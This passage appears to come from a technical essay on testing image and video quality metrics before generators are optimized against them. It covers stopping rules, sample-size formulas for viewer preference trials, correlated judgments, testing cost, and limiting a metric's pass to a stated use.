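If the statement of use allows several optimizers, developers need to test the metric with each one. MANIQA resisted some attacks well and others poorly, so success with one optimizer is little evidence of success with another. Developers also have to repeat the tests after repairing a metric, because a repair may fix only one exploitable flaw, as the repair to PESQ did.

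The trial also provides a stopping rule. Developers find the last point before viewers in any run stopped preferring the optimized version, and record the score, the number of steps and the distance from the original generator at that point. Later training has to stop when it reaches any of these limits or when the held-out metrics begin to fall. A limit on the score alone isn't enough, because an optimizer can reach the same score with a good picture or a bad one, as Kuznetsov and colleagues found with VMAF.

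### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose viewers choose between an image from the optimized generator and one from the control. If the metric made no difference, they would choose the optimized image 50% of the time. To detect a true preference of p, the number of independent comparisons required is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

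The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists.

| True preference for the optimized version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 783 comparisons, viewers would have to choose the optimized version at least 53.5% of the time for the result to be significant. Testing at several points makes a false success more likely. A simple correction for four points divides the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the number of comparisons needed at each point from 783 to about 1,113.

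If a study finds no significant difference between the two versions, developers should count the result as inconclusive, not as a pass, because a small study can easily miss real damage.

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, which is not true when many people judge the same images. If the optimized version of one portrait has an obvious flaw, nearly everyone will reject it. The twenty-fifth rejection adds little to what the first few showed, and it provides no information about other portraits. For k image pairs with m judgments each, the number of independent comparisons to which they are equivalent is

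$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r},$$

where r is the correlation between two people's judgments of the same pair. Suppose 25 people judge 40 pairs and r is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. The 1,000 judgments are then worth only about 122 independent ones. Adding viewers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of them could not raise the total above 133.

Adding image pairs helps much more than adding judges per pair. With r at 0.3, developers could get the equivalent of 783 independent comparisons by having 25 people judge each of 257 pairs, which takes 6,425 judgments. With only three people per pair, they would need 418 pairs but only 1,254 judgments.

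Judgments by the same person are also related, because someone who likes vivid colours will favour them in every picture. In the diffusion experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the participants. This accounts for differences in taste but not for the choice of photographs, and there were only 20 photographs for each pair of metrics.

Likewise, if all 783 comparisons use outputs from one training run, they provide good evidence about that run but very little about what another seed would produce.

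### Cost, ageing and untested optimizers

The viewing tests should be feasible. Five runs with four test points each and 783 comparisons per point would require 15,660 judgments. At ten seconds each, that is about 44 hours of viewing, or less than an hour for each of 50 people. Zvezdakova and colleagues collected more judgments than this for just five videos. Training five generators and five controls may well cost more than the viewing tests.

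Developers can save money by running the cheapest tests first. Many metrics will fail the alteration test, which requires no training. plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage* documents software for constructing MAD images, so developers don't have to write their own. At early points in the trial, 194 comparisons are enough to detect a 60% preference in either direction.

How much testing a metric needs can also depend on how much freedom the optimizer has. Choosing the best of four outputs changes the results only slightly, so testing the metric against ratings of ordinary outputs covers most of the risk. That is not enough when the optimizer trains all of a generator's weights, so the metric then needs the full trial.

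Metrics also become outdated as the systems they evaluate improve. ITU's P.1204 family originally covered three video codecs. According to SIGMM Records, ITU has since extended one of its metrics to a newer codec, AV1, and plans to extend the whole family to another, VVC. Image generators also change quickly, and a pass for one version may not apply to the next. For example, HPS had opposite effects on the realism of the small and large versions of Janus-Pro. A pass should therefore name the version of the generator and expire when developers replace that version. Developers can first repeat the cheaper tests on the new outputs, but they need a new trial to renew the pass.

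The most serious objection is that nobody can test a metric against every optimizer, because there is no limit to the ways someone could optimize it. A new training method, a higher learning rate or more steps may expose a loophole that did not appear in the trial. More testing can reduce this risk for a particular use but can't remove it in general.

For this reason, a pass should apply only to the stated use. In medicine, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) similarly question, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, whether one successful external test is enough to claim that a model works in its intended clinical setting. In the holographic display experiments, CVVDP was unsuitable when Chen and colleagues used it to adjust pixels but suitable when they used it to choose a few weights, so neither general approval nor a general ban would have been correct.

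To make a pass useful, a tester might report that version 2 of a metric is suitable for tuning a particular super-resolution model on landscape photographs, using a low-rank addition to the weights, for up to 20,000 steps and up to a score of 72. The tester would add that viewers judged appearance without seeing the input, that five training runs showed no harm, and that nobody has tested the metric on faces, text or medical scans.
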